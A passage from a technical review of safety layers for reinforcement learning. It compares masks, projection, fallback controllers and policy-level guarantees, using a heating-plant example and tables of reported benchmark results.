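Unlike projection, the mask also changes proposals that were already safe. For example, it turns 0.7 and 0.6 MW into 0.613 and 0.6 MW. This makes it unsuitable for protecting an existing controller whose safe actions should stay as they are.

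*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the ray mask to star-shaped sets, in which the straight line from the centre to any member stays inside the set. The heating plant's full feasible set has two separate pieces, so it is not star-shaped. A designer could have the agent first choose which units run, using a discrete mask, and then choose their settings, using a ray mask.

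The generator mask applies to zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes built from line segments. Each column of a matrix G, called a generator, describes one segment. The agent chooses a number between −1 and 1 for each generator, and the layer outputs c + G × (the agent's numbers), where c is the zonotope's center. Normally distributed noise can push the numbers outside this range, so the layer must clip them first.

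In the heating example, let c be 0.45 MW from the boiler and 0.75 MW from the CHP unit. One generator, (0.16, −0.16), shifts heat between the units, and the other, (0.09, 0.09), changes the total. If the agent chooses 0.5 for both generators' coefficients, the layer sets the boiler to 0.575 MW and the CHP unit to 0.715 MW, for a total of 1.29 MW. This zonotope covers 70% of the feasible settings with both units on, compared with 20% for the largest box.

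The distributional mask is the continuous version of the discrete mask. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the safe set and rescales the rest. When the safe set is a general convex set, Stolz and colleagues sample actions with a random walk inside the set.

For a box, Stolz and colleagues give a formula in their later work on truncated distributions, provided that the policy draws each setting independently. If F(x) is the probability that the policy proposes a setting below x, and the safe range is l to u, the layer draws y uniformly between 0 and 1 and sends

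F⁻¹(F(l) + y × (F(u) − F(l))).

Suppose the boiler runs alone, its safe range is 1.02 to 1.38 MW, and the proposed actions are normally distributed around 1.5 MW with a standard deviation of 0.2 MW. Only 27% of draws from this distribution would be safe, but the formula always gives a safe action. For y = 0.5, it gives 1.285 MW.

A method that needs no solver during training can still need one at evaluation, which normally uses the policy's most likely action instead of a random draw. For a normal distribution with independent settings, the most likely safe action is the one closest to the policy's mean, with each distance divided by that setting's standard deviation. If the safe set is a box, finding this action only requires clipping the mean to the box's limits. A general convex set requires a quadratic program, and the problem is NP-hard for general non-convex sets.

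### Where does the safe set come from?

All these masks first need the set of safe actions. Stolz and colleagues compute it by finding the largest zonotope whose actions all keep the next state in a control-invariant set. For linearised dynamics, this is an exponential cone program, a type of convex problem, and a solver must run again for each new state. The ray mask then needs a linear program to find the edge of the zonotope.

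The drawback appears in two of the tasks. In one, a point robot had to avoid an obstacle, so its safe set changed at every step. In the other, a simulated walking robot had a fixed limit on its total power.

| Method | Point robot: return | Point robot: training | Walking robot: return | Walking robot: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | −71 | 0.05 hours | 1.2 | 0.35 hours |
| Random safe replacement | −60 | 0.82 hours | 235 | 0.88 hours |
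| Ray mask | −20 | 0.87 hours | 1,942 | 0.96 hours |
| Generator mask | 19 | 0.70 hours | 1,444 | 0.56 hours |
| Distributional mask | −14 | 1.62 hours | – | About 60 hours |

The generator mask itself adds only a matrix multiplication. With the fixed set, training took 1.6 times as long as without a mask. With the changing set, it took about 15 times as long, mainly because of the optimisation that computes the set.

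The masks gave the best returns in both tasks, although the results for the walking robot varied widely between runs. The unrestricted walking robot scored poorly because each episode ended as soon as it exceeded the power limit. Without that rule, its return was 2,178, slightly higher than with the ray mask, but only 0.05% of its actions stayed within the limit. In two quadrotor tasks, masks and replacement performed about equally.

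The power limit requires the squares of the six settings to add up to at most 1, so the allowed settings form a ball of radius 1. Stolz and colleagues approximated this ball with a zonotope of 36 generators. The ray mask could have used the ball itself without a solver, because every point on its edge is at distance 1 from the centre.

Box masks were a poor alternative for one of the quadrotors. Its two thrusts jointly determine how it climbs and turns, and when Stolz and colleagues restricted the safe set to a box, the optimisation often found no solution.

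*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), like the certified controller library for drones, avoids computing a new set at each step. The agent chooses controller gains, which determine how strongly the controller reacts to errors, from a range the designer has proved safe in advance.

Whether a mask counts as solver-free therefore depends on how the designer represents the set:

| Map | Safe sets it accepts | Solver-free at run time? |
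|---|---|---|
| Discrete mask | Any finite set | Yes, but it checks every action |
| Box rescaling | Boxes | Yes, if the limits come from a formula or table |
| Gauge map | Polytopes with a known interior point | Yes, if a safe controller supplies the point |
| Ray mask | Convex or star-shaped sets with a known centre | Yes for a set given by linear inequalities, no for a general zonotope |
| Generator mask | Zonotopes with a fixed number of generators | Yes, if the zonotope is fixed or comes from a formula |
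| Distributional mask | Convex sets | Yes for random draws from a known set, but not generally for the most likely action |

### CALOS: trying every combination

If only a few constraints can bind, the layer can try every combination of them. Dalal and colleagues mention this option, and *CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a simulated quadrotor. The layer corrects the three torques that turn the drone about its axes. Four linear inequalities limit the drone's tilt to 60°, and a fifth makes a measure of tilt error and rotation speed shrink over time.

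At most three independent constraints can bind when there are three unknowns. The layer therefore considers no binding constraint, each single constraint, each pair and each group of three, which makes 1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26 cases. In each case it proceeds as follows:

1. It treats the chosen constraints as equations and solves a small linear system for the closest torque and one multiplier λ per constraint.
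2. It rejects the case if any λ is negative, because the torque could then move closer to the proposal without breaking that constraint.
3. It also rejects the case if the torque breaks any of the other constraints.

Of the remaining torques, the layer sends the one closest to the proposal.

The same method fixes the failed correction in the heating example. For the band's upper edge and the CHP minimum, it gives 0.88 and 0.5 MW with positive multipliers (0.62 and 0.32), so it accepts the case. The two-unit plant has only 33 cases across all four on/off combinations, but the robot arm in OptLayer, with six joints and 56 constraints, would have about 37 million.

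This version, CALOS-QP, counts as solver-free because it solves a fixed number of small linear systems rather than improving a guess step by step. A second version, CALOS-P, repeats an approximate correction and is closer to an ordinary solver.

Neither version guarantees that the drone stays within its 60° tilt limit. If no case works, CALOS-QP applies the uncorrected action and only clamps the actuators to their physical limits, which protects the hardware but doesn't limit the tilt. CALOS-QP had no roll violations on the training path, but when the drone started far from that path, its roll reached 99.9° and stayed beyond the limit for up to nine steps in a row. Cesareo and colleagues mention a maximum of three steps in their conclusion, but that figure is for CALOS-P, whose largest roll was 71.5°.

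These violations occurred even though CALOS-QP found a solution at every step and never used its fallback. The five constraints do not include the motors' torque limits, so a likely explanation is that some solutions required torques that the motors could not deliver. Adding these limits would make each solution physically possible, but some states would then have no solution. To avoid those states, the layer would need a control-invariant set, as in the braking example.

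### Unrolling a solver into a network

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, keep the solver's steps but fix their number. Their starting point is the predictive safety filter, which for a linear system is a quadratic program over a sequence of planned actions y. The coefficients of its constraints normally come from a model. Yin and colleagues learn them instead, in the form

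Hy + Wx + b ≥ 0,

where x is the current state and H, W and b are the learned numbers. The filter runs about ten rounds of a standard solving method. Each round consists of linear operations and a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, just like a layer of a neural network. Reinforcement learning adjusts the coefficients, with penalties for violating constraints and for changing the proposal.

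On a simulated cart with a pole, the filter had no violations in 100 test episodes at any noise level. It needed about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step, compared with 2.2 million for a conventional predictive filter. At the highest noise level, the conventional filter's solver found no feasible solution, and an ordinary neural network trained as a filter broke the constraints in up to 9.6% of steps.

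These results are for the finished filter. Training relies on penalties, so it does not prevent violations while the filter is learning.

Yin and colleagues also propose a way to certify the finished filter by checking whether any state in a chosen safe set, combined with any proposed action, could lead to a next state outside the set. This is a non-convex optimisation problem, but a semidefinite program can bound the worst case. If the bound shows that the state never leaves the set, the guarantee holds for any policy. The calculation takes place offline, after training.

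The certificate requires the system's linear model, although the filter learns without one and the simulated cart was nonlinear. It also assumes that the filter solves its quadratic program exactly, which ten rounds do not ensure. Yin and colleagues suggest running the solver until it converges, but then the filter's computing time would no longer be fixed. They report no completed certificate for any of their three test systems, so the evidence for safety is experimental.

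Fixing the number of rounds makes the computing time predictable, but the filter still uses a solver. Both it and OptLayer, which also stopped its solver after ten rounds, search iteratively for the solution of a quadratic program. A designer could try to certify the ten-round network directly, since it only performs linear operations and replaces negative numbers. Such a certificate would cover the actions the filter actually sends, even when the search is unfinished.

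## What does correcting actions do to learning?

When a safety layer changes an action, the reward and next state come from an action the agent did not propose. What the agent learns from that step depends on whether its memory pairs the result with the proposed action or the corrected one.

### Four ways to record a corrected step

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of record. Suppose demand in the heating plant is 1.2 MW and the agent proposes 1.5 MW from the boiler and 0.8 MW from the CHP unit. The layer instead sends the fallback action, 0.2 MW from the boiler and 1.0 MW from the CHP unit. The reward for this action is −7, and the penalty for a rejected proposal is 1.

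| Record | Stored action | Stored reward | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 1.5 and 0.8 MW | −7 | This proposal is as good as the fallback action |
| Proposed action with penalty | 1.5 and 0.8 MW | −8 | This proposal is slightly worse than the fallback action |
| Executed action | 0.2 and 1.0 MW | −7 | What the fallback action does, but nothing about the proposal |
| Both | One record of each | −8 and −7 | What the fallback action does, and that the proposal is worse |

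SafeFallback stores both records. GiveSafe and ARAM store a rejected proposal as a step that leaves the state unchanged, which is a fifth possibility.

With the first kind of record, nothing in training discourages the agent from relying on the layer. If the fallback action is better than the safe actions the agent has found so far, the agent can learn to propose unsafe actions in order to trigger the fallback. With the third kind, the critic is never trained on the outcome of the rejected proposal, so its prediction for that proposal is an extrapolation. If the prediction is too high, the agent keeps proposing the same action.

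The choice also depends on the learning algorithm. Off-policy algorithms, such as TD3, can learn from actions that another policy chose, so executed actions suit them. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), assume that the current policy chose every recorded action. For a normally distributed policy, each update shifts the mean in proportion to

(recorded action − mean) / σ²,

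multiplied by how much better the result was than expected. If the boiler proposals have a mean of 1.5 MW and a standard deviation σ of 0.2 MW, a typical draw lies 0.2 MW from the mean and gives a factor of 5. The fallback setting of 0.2 MW gives a factor of −32.5. One action that the policy would almost never have chosen then has 6.5 times the influence of a typical draw.

### What the agent gets to explore

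Correction also changes which actions the agent experiences. Suppose the boiler runs alone with a safe range of 1.02 to 1.38 MW, and the proposals again have a mean of 1.5 MW and a standard deviation of 0.2 MW. About 27% of the proposals pass the check.

| Safety layer | Settings that the boiler receives |
|---|---|
| Projection | Exactly 1.38 MW in 73% of steps and exactly 1.02 MW in 1% |
| Fixed fallback of 1.2 MW | Exactly 1.2 MW in 73% of steps |
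| Random safe replacement | An even spread over the safe range in 73% of steps |
| Box rescaling | A normal distribution around 1.28 MW with a standard deviation of 0.04 MW |

In the first three rows, the remaining steps use the agent's own proposals.

Projection gives the agent a lot of experience at the boundary and little inside it. Krasowski and colleagues noticed in their experiments that an action on the boundary often left few safe actions for the next step, and that several unsafe proposals in a row could leave almost none. Likewise, once the vehicle in the braking example has used up its spare distance, full braking is its only safe action.

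Random replacement lets the agent explore the whole safe range but makes less use of what it has learned. Box rescaling preserves the shape of the agent's exploration, but here it also reduces the noise to a fifth of its original level.

### Action aliasing

A less visible effect of projection on learning is that many proposals lead to one executed action, and therefore to the same reward and next state. With both heating units on, projection turns a proposal of 1.0 and 0.98 MW into 0.7 and 0.68 MW, and it turns 0.8 and 0.78 MW into the same action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls this action aliasing.

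TD3 improves its policy by changing each action in the direction in which the critic's predicted future reward rises fastest. An accurate critic gives both of these proposals the same value, so its slope along the line between them is zero. The agent can still learn to shift heat from one unit to the other, but it gets no signal to produce less heat in total.

When a proposal projects to a corner of the feasible set, the slope is zero in every direction because nearby proposals project to the same point. The original proposal of 1.5 and 0.8 MW and all proposals close to it project to 0.88 and 0.5 MW. A fixed fallback makes the slope zero for every rejected proposal.

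A constant penalty lowers the whole flat region by the same amount, so it creates a step at the edge but no slope inside. A penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions creates a slope inside the region. With a weight of 1, this penalty is 0.18 for the proposal of 1.0 and 0.98 MW and 0.02 for the proposal of 0.8 and 0.78 MW, so the agent gains by moving towards the band.

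### The first benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues were the first to compare replacement, projection and masking on the same tasks, in a paper posted in 2022 and published in 2023. The two tasks were to balance an inverted pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor at a fixed point despite bounded disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. All the safety layers used the same control-invariant set. The researchers trained five algorithms ten times each: TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep Q-network, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions.

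All the safety layers prevented violations, and random safe replacement earned the highest training reward among them on the quadrotor task, averaged over the five algorithms. The next table gives the average rewards of three of these algorithms after training, where values closer to zero are better. The columns without a penalty use the proposed-action record.

| Algorithm | No layer | Replacement | Replacement with penalty | Projection | Projection with penalty | Masking |
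|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.16 |

The average combines algorithms with different results. Masking was best with TD3, and discrete PPO did as well without a layer as with the best layer. Without a layer, continuous PPO and TD3 had violation rates of 94% and 95%.

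Projection also intervened more often. With SAC, it changed 52% of the agent's actions after training, compared with 5% for random replacement. Small numerical errors sometimes made the projection problem infeasible, so the researchers needed a backup. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller.

On average across the algorithms, the penalty record gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. For a fixed fallback controller, the method in the benchmark most similar to SafeFallback, the penalty improved the result from −0.34 to −0.19 with discrete PPO and from −0.26 to −0.20 with TD3, but slightly worsened it from −0.27 to −0.31 with continuous PPO.

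The executed-action record failed with PPO, as we would expect from the calculation above. After training with random replacement and this record, the layer still had to correct 86% of the actions of continuous PPO, compared with 10% after training with the penalty record. With TD3 the figures were 7% and 13%, so the executed-action record did no harm there. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalty record where possible and the executed-action record only for off-policy algorithms.

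These results come from two small tasks. On the pendulum, nearly all the combinations performed equally well. Both tasks reward the agent for staying near a target in the middle of the safe set. This probably favours random replacement, since a random safe action usually lies well inside the set. A task whose best action lies on the boundary would suit projection better.

### Should the projection be part of the policy?

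So far the agent has treated the safety layer as part of the plant. A designer can instead make the projection the last step of the policy, as OptLayer did, and train through it. The critic then judges only executed actions, so it has no flat region. But the update now has to multiply the critic's slope by the derivative of the projection. For a single binding constraint g·x ≤ b, this derivative is the matrix

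I − ggᵀ/(g·g),

where I is the identity matrix. At the upper edge of the heating band, g is (1, 1). Raising only the boiler proposal by 0.1 MW therefore raises the executed boiler setting by 0.05 MW and lowers the executed CHP setting by 0.05 MW. Raising both proposals by 0.1 MW changes nothing, so the signal about total heat is lost again.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same in both designs. For some on-policy algorithms whose critic depends only on the state, even the individual updates are identical. The designs differ for deterministic policies such as TD3's. In the aliased direction, the derivative of the projection is exactly zero, but a learned critic is never perfectly flat, and its errors can leave a usable gradient.

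They tested three remedies with TD3 on four tasks. When the projection was part of the environment, they subtracted the squared-distance penalty from the reward. When it was part of the policy, they either added the squared distance to the policy's training loss or trained a second critic to predict future penalties. The distance loss can bring proposals only as far as the boundary, while the penalty critic can move them inside it. The table shows average returns over seven training runs, using the best of four penalty weights for each remedy.

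| Task | In environment | In environment, penalty | In policy | In policy, distance loss | In policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation among obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, projection in the policy was clearly worse than projection in the environment on three tasks, and some training runs did not converge. With remedies, projection in the policy matched or beat projection in the environment but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. Penalties also need careful tuning. On the pendulum with projection in the environment, the largest penalty weight lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5.

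Markgraf and colleagues saw no convergence failures when the projection was part of the environment, but *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports some on a cart that balances a pole. If aliasing covers much of the action range early in training, the critic can learn a value that does not depend on the action, and learning stops. No run stalled with both the distance penalty and a critic trained on proposed actions.

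The environment design is the natural choice for solver-free layers. It needs no derivative, so it works with a fallback rule or a random forest. The designer can add the distance penalty with a few arithmetic operations.

### When does safety cost no final performance?

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020), by Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, warns that a projected policy may not be optimal if training ignored the projection. Suppose an agent trained without projection learns to save gas by switching both heating units off. Projection would then run each unit at 0.51 MW, the closest safe action, even if 0.2 MW from the boiler and 0.82 MW from the CHP unit were cheaper.

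Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this loss can disappear if the layer is present during training as well as afterwards. They call a safety layer perfect if it always sends a safe action and never changes a proposal that is already safe. An action counts as safe if every state that can follow it lies in the largest control-invariant set. The theorem has these main premises:

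- a perfect safety layer exists;
- every training episode starts inside the largest control-invariant set;
- the system, the rewards and the layer do not change over time;
- the rewards are bounded.

Under these conditions, the best policy for the system with the layer achieves the same return as the best policy that never violates a constraint. A policy within ε of the first return is therefore within ε of the second.

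The proof compares two equations. Let f(s, a) be the action that the layer sends when the agent proposes a. With the layer in place, the best achievable value V of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, f(s, a)) + γ × expected V(next state) }.

Without the layer, the value of the best safe policy satisfies the same equation, except that the maximum covers only safe actions and the system receives a itself. Since f(s, a) is always safe and the agent can execute any safe action by proposing it, both maxima cover the same executed actions, and the equations are identical. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values are equal.

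The proof holds for any method of correcting unsafe proposals, as long as the result is safe. A crude fallback does not reduce final performance if the agent can learn to propose the best safe action itself. A penalty for unsafe proposals does not change the best achievable value either, since an agent that proposes only safe actions never incurs it. But a noisy policy does incur it: if the best boiler setting is exactly at the limit of 1.38 MW, about half the proposals centred there are unsafe, so a large penalty pushes the agent away from that setting.

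This result is consistent with the findings on action aliasing. The theorem shows where the optimum lies and preserves an algorithm's existing convergence proofs. It doesn't show that a neural network will reach the optimum by following a gradient that may be zero, or how long training will take.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside walls. They used two imperfect learned safety layers. One used a learned safety value, and the other simulated a learned backup policy for up to 100 steps to check whether the car would stop, much as MPS does.

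The layer with the simulated backup had no violations in five training runs per task. The layer with the learned value had some, but fewer than either constrained policy optimisation, a method that limits expected cost, or SAC without a layer. Both layers matched or exceeded the final returns of these two methods. On the circle task, the simulated backup gave the fastest learning and the highest return, probably because the agent wasted less time driving into walls.

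These counts cover only the training of the driving policy, which took 100,000 or 150,000 steps. Training the backup policy and the safety value beforehand took two million steps in the simulator.

*FAITH* (2026) applies the same separation to high-dimensional systems. It trains the driving or walking policy with PPO, pairing each action the policy proposes with the reward from the action that is executed, and adds no safety term to the reward.

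### Which solver-free methods are permissive enough?

The equality in the proof requires only that the agent can obtain every safe action through some proposal, which is slightly weaker than requiring a perfect layer. A mask that moves safe proposals can therefore qualify, as long as its outputs cover the whole safe set.

| Method | Can the agent obtain every safe action? |
|---|---|
| SafeFallback and GiveSafe | Yes, if one-step checks are sufficient and the check rejects no safe action |
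| Shield for a finite system | Yes, if its model includes only transitions that can really happen |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Nearly, apart from grid errors |
| Gauge map and ray mask | Yes within the set they receive, which may be smaller than the full safe set |
| Box rescaling | Only if the safe set is a box |
| MPS and Simplex | Only actions from which the backup is known to recover |
| Certified controller library | Only actions that its controllers can produce |

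The simplest methods do well here. In the heating plant with freely switching units, SafeFallback chooses poor replacement actions, but this does not limit the final policy, because every action that meets the constraint passes an exact check.

A simulated backup, the main solver-free option for larger systems, doesn't meet the condition in general. Oh and colleagues give no bound on the loss for a layer that is only nearly perfect, and the size of the safe set predicts that loss poorly. A backup that recovers from 98% of the safe states could still exclude the fastest route if that route passes through the other 2%.

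## Does the guarantee hold for random and offline-trained policies?

A designer may want to put a safety layer around a policy that was trained without one. Ceusters and colleagues use a general argument to include offline-trained agents in their guarantee, but they tested their layers only with random agents and agents that learned online.

### Why the source of a proposal does not matter

The induction proof for verified safe actions depends only on the actions that reach the system, so the proposed actions can come from a neural network, a random number generator or a person. Oh and colleagues likewise prove, in the first part of their theorem, that a perfect safety layer keeps a learning agent's system inside the largest control-invariant set, whatever sequence of policies the training algorithm produces. A designer can therefore compute the layer once and reuse it for several tasks,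 as long as the dynamics and the constraints stay the same.

The proof also requires a verified safe starting state, which matters when someone switches a layer on during operation. If the vehicle in the braking example is already 5 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, no layer can prevent a collision.

### Is a random agent a hard test?

A random agent is a useful test because it has learned nothing about safety, so any safety in the results must come from the layer. It also proposes many unsafe actions, which the layer has to correct.

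But a random agent rarely reaches the most dangerous states. Suppose the vehicle starts from rest and picks a new acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s² every 0.1 seconds. The random accelerations largely cancel, so after ten seconds the vehicle is typically moving at about 3 m/s and can stop in 0.9 m. An agent rewarded for speed would accelerate fully and reach 10 m/s in two seconds, which would test the layer at a speed where braking takes 10 m.

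A trained agent also exploits whatever the check allows. Suppose the check mistakenly passes one in every thousand possible actions. A random agent in the heating plant would choose such an action less than once a week on average. If the action saves money, a trained agent may choose it at all 672 steps that week. Deliberately searching for actions that pass the check but break the constraint would be a harder test than using either agent.

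### Which layers can answer any proposal?

SafeFallback can replace any proposed action because the replacement depends only on the state. The same is true of model predictive shielding and Simplex, which switch to a backup controller. Action projection also works for any proposed action if the solver returns a solution in time.

GiveSafe relies on the policy to propose a safe action. A frozen deterministic policy would repeat a rejected action forever, and nothing in the pseudo-code of Ceusters and colleagues would end the loop. This is an inference from the algorithm, not a reported failure. The trained GiveSafe agent finished its test week, so it must have eventually proposed a different action after any rejection.

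Randomness does not help much if the policy is narrow. When proposals were centred on 1.5 MW from the boiler and 0.8 MW from the CHP unit, with a standard deviation of 0.2 MW, about one draw in 1,760 passed. If a frozen policy has a standard deviation of 0.1 MW instead, about one draw in 26 billion passes. At a millisecond per check, the search would take 300 days on average.

The claim about offline-trained agents therefore holds for SafeFallback, if its fallback is safe, but not for GiveSafe as written. A designer could repair GiveSafe by capping the number of draws and adding a safe fallback, or by widening the noise after each failure until the layer draws uniformly from the whole range. With the second repair, the plant would receive a random safe action that depends little on the policy.

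The discrete mask rescales the probabilities of the safe actions, so it is undefined if a frozen policy puts all its probability on one forbidden action. The ray mask is always defined, but it does not suit a policy trained without it, because it also changes proposed actions that were already safe. A library of certified controllers cannot be used with an existing policy that outputs motor commands instead of choosing a controller.

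### Adding a layer after training

A layer that keeps an unfamiliar policy safe may still make it perform badly. Oh and colleagues cite earlier reports that policies trained without a safety layer keep choosing unsafe actions, so the system oscillates between the policy's actions and the layer's corrections. For example, a vehicle whose policy was trained without a wall would accelerate toward it, brake when the layer overrides the policy, and accelerate again. The vehicle would end up stopped in front of the wall because the policy never learned to drive around it.

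Corrections can also take the system into states that the training data did not cover. Huang, Chang and colleagues measured this on a real robot arm in *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026). They used two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The models learned from a fixed set of human demonstrations, so they had no contact with the safety layer during training. The layer used a control barrier function and a quadratic program, so it was not solver-free, but a fallback can also push a robot into unfamiliar states.

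The ordinary demonstrations included obstacles that were never in the way, whereas an obstacle always blocked the direct path in the tests. The last two columns below show policies trained on the same number of demonstrations, but with more varied movements.

| Model and task | Success without layer | Success with layer | With layer, varied paths | With layer, paths around obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
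| π0.5, put sponge into basket | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, close drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, put sponge into basket | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, close drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 runs, so 5% is a single success. Without the layer, the arm hit the obstacle in every run, including the successful ones. With the layer, it had no collisions in 240 runs, whichever model and demonstrations the policy came from. This is good evidence that the layer's protection did not depend on the policy. However, the layer gave no hard guarantee, because it estimated the obstacle's shape from camera images.

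The loss of performance was severe for π0.5 and mixed for GR00T N1.5. The two right-hand columns support the explanation that unfamiliar states caused much of the loss. The varied paths contained no obstacles to avoid, but they taught the policy to continue from more positions. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding demonstrations brings the training states closer to the states the robot meets behind the layer, if the new demonstrations are closer to those states than the existing ones. The proof treats the states behind the layer as fixed, but they change when the policy changes.

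A layer can reduce the problem by choosing corrections that keep the policy in states similar to its training data. The layer in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) slows the robot along its planned path instead of pushing it off the path. On a real robot, policies trained on demonstrations succeeded in about 80% of trials with or without this layer, and their success rate was 37% higher with it than with a control barrier filter. In principle, such a layer could work without a solver by checking a short list of speeds, from full speed down to a stop. Huang and colleagues object that a robot that only slows down cannot complete its task when something permanently blocks the path.

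An unsuitable policy would do less harm in the heating plant, because corrections there lead to few unfamiliar states, apart from unfamiliar charge levels in the stores. If SafeFallback overruled the policy at every step, the plant would run on the priority rule.

If the policy can be trained further, it can learn to work with the layer. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive game, calls it critical to use the same safety filter in training and deployment, because the policy then learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that training with a filter also makes learning more efficient, because the agent explores only safe states, and that it occasionally improves final performance.

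### Removing the layer: SAILR

A policy trained behind a layer still needs that layer after training. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee applies to the corrected actions. When Huang and colleagues removed their layer, the π0.5 policies trained on varied demonstrations avoided collisions in only 65% to 80% of runs on the sponge task, and in 35% to 50% with unfamiliar obstacles.

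A designer may still want to remove the layer, for instance because it needs a planner that is too slow for the finished product. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, present a method called SAILR that limits the risk after removal. The designer supplies a backup policy and an estimate of the risk of failure if the system takes a given action and follows the backup from then on. At every step:

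1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The layer compares the estimated risk of this action with that of the backup's action.
3. If the proposal is riskier by more than a threshold η, the backup takes over.
4. The agent's training record ends at that point with a reward of −1.

For any policy behind the layer, the risk of failure is at most

estimated risk of the backup at the start + (σ + η)/(1 − γ),

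where σ measures how far the risk estimate can be too optimistic from one step to the next. With γ = 0.99, a backup risk of 0.1%, σ = 0 and η = 0.0001, the limit is 1.1%. If the backup never fails and σ and η are both zero, the limit is zero, which makes the constraint hard for every policy.

Removing the layer raises the limit by ε, the amount by which the trained policy's total reward in the penalised problem falls short of the best possible. A near-optimal policy rarely triggers the layer, because frequent interventions would incur too many penalties. Since the layer changes nothing until it first intervenes, such a policy behaves almost the same without it.

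This second limit applies to one policy and is useful only if that policy is very close to optimal. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 the total can reach 100. If the best policy earns 100 and the trained one earns 99, ε is 1 and the limit on added risk exceeds 100%. To limit the added risk to 5%, the trained policy would have to earn 99.95. A larger penalty for interventions reduces the added risk in proportion but weakens the guarantee on reward.

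SAILR covers training as well as deployment, but normally with a chance constraint. The risk is also discounted, so late failures count for less. A policy that always failed at step 300 would have a discounted risk of only 5%. The guarantee also requires that the system cannot leave an unsafe state, that unsafe states earn no reward, and that every state where the layer might intervene has an action it would accept.

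An experiment with the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, shows why the last condition matters. One of the runner's links had to stay within a range of heights. With a simple rule based on the link's predicted height, no violations occurred in training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. Wagener and colleagues suspect that some states had no acceptable action, so the agent could collect rewards on the way to such a state and accept the penalty at the end. With a layer that planned several steps ahead, the finished policies were consistently safe. That layer optimised a sequence of actions while the system ran, so SAILR removed the solver from deployment but not from training.

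### Building the constraint into the policy: POLICEd RL

*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) surrounds the unsafe region with a buffer and, instead of using a safety layer, trains the policy to push the system back whenever it enters the buffer. Checking a neural network at every point of the buffer would be difficult, so the method forces the network to be affine there, meaning its output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the state variables. The designer then has to check only the buffer's corners.

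Suppose the agent controls the charging rate of the heating plant's hot-water store. The store holds 3.5 MWh and takes in at most 0.5 MW, or 0.125 MWh per step, so it cannot jump across a buffer from 3.375 to 3.5 MWh in one step. If the policy does not charge the store at any corner of the buffer, it does not charge it anywhere inside either, because the policy is affine there and its output at each point is a weighted average of its outputs at the corners.

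Most systems are not exactly affine. Let ε now be an upper limit on the error when an affine model predicts how fast the constrained quantity changes. The proof then has three steps:

1. At every corner, the quantity must fall at a rate of at least 2ε, so the affine model predicts a fall of at least ε.
2. The model and the policy are both affine, so the model predicts a fall of at least ε throughout the buffer.
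3. The true rate differs from the prediction by at most ε, so the quantity never rises inside the buffer and cannot cross it.

The result is a hard guarantee for one finished policy. The guarantee requires deterministic dynamics, a single linear constraint and an action that directly affects the constrained quantity's rate of change. A constraint on the vehicle's distance from the wall does not qualify, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. The designer also needs a reliable value for ε. Bouvier and colleagues estimate it from random samples, which could miss the largest error.

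The guarantee begins only when the policy passes the test at every corner, so it doesn't cover training, when the agent learns from penalties for violations. To test the corners, training repeatedly placed a simulated pendulum right at the limit, which would be dangerous with real equipment.

In another simulation, a robot arm with seven joints had to reach a target without entering a forbidden region. The table shows results from 500 test episodes after training. PPO-Barrier learns a barrier function, and CPO stands for constrained policy optimisation.

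| Method | Reached target | Reached target without violation | Episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLICEd RL | 93.4% | 93.4% | 100% |
| PPO-Barrier | 100% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| CPO | 2.0% | 2.0% | 89.9% |
| TD3 with penalty | 75.8% | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| POLICEd RL without penalty | 48.0% | 41.6% | 41.6% |

The last row shows that an affine buffer gives no protection unless the policy also learns to push the system away from the constraint. Once the policy passes the corner test, it runs as an ordinary neural network, with no check or solver at each step. Further training changes the weights, so the designer then has to test the corners again.

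## What is left of the guarantee when the constraint functions are wrong?

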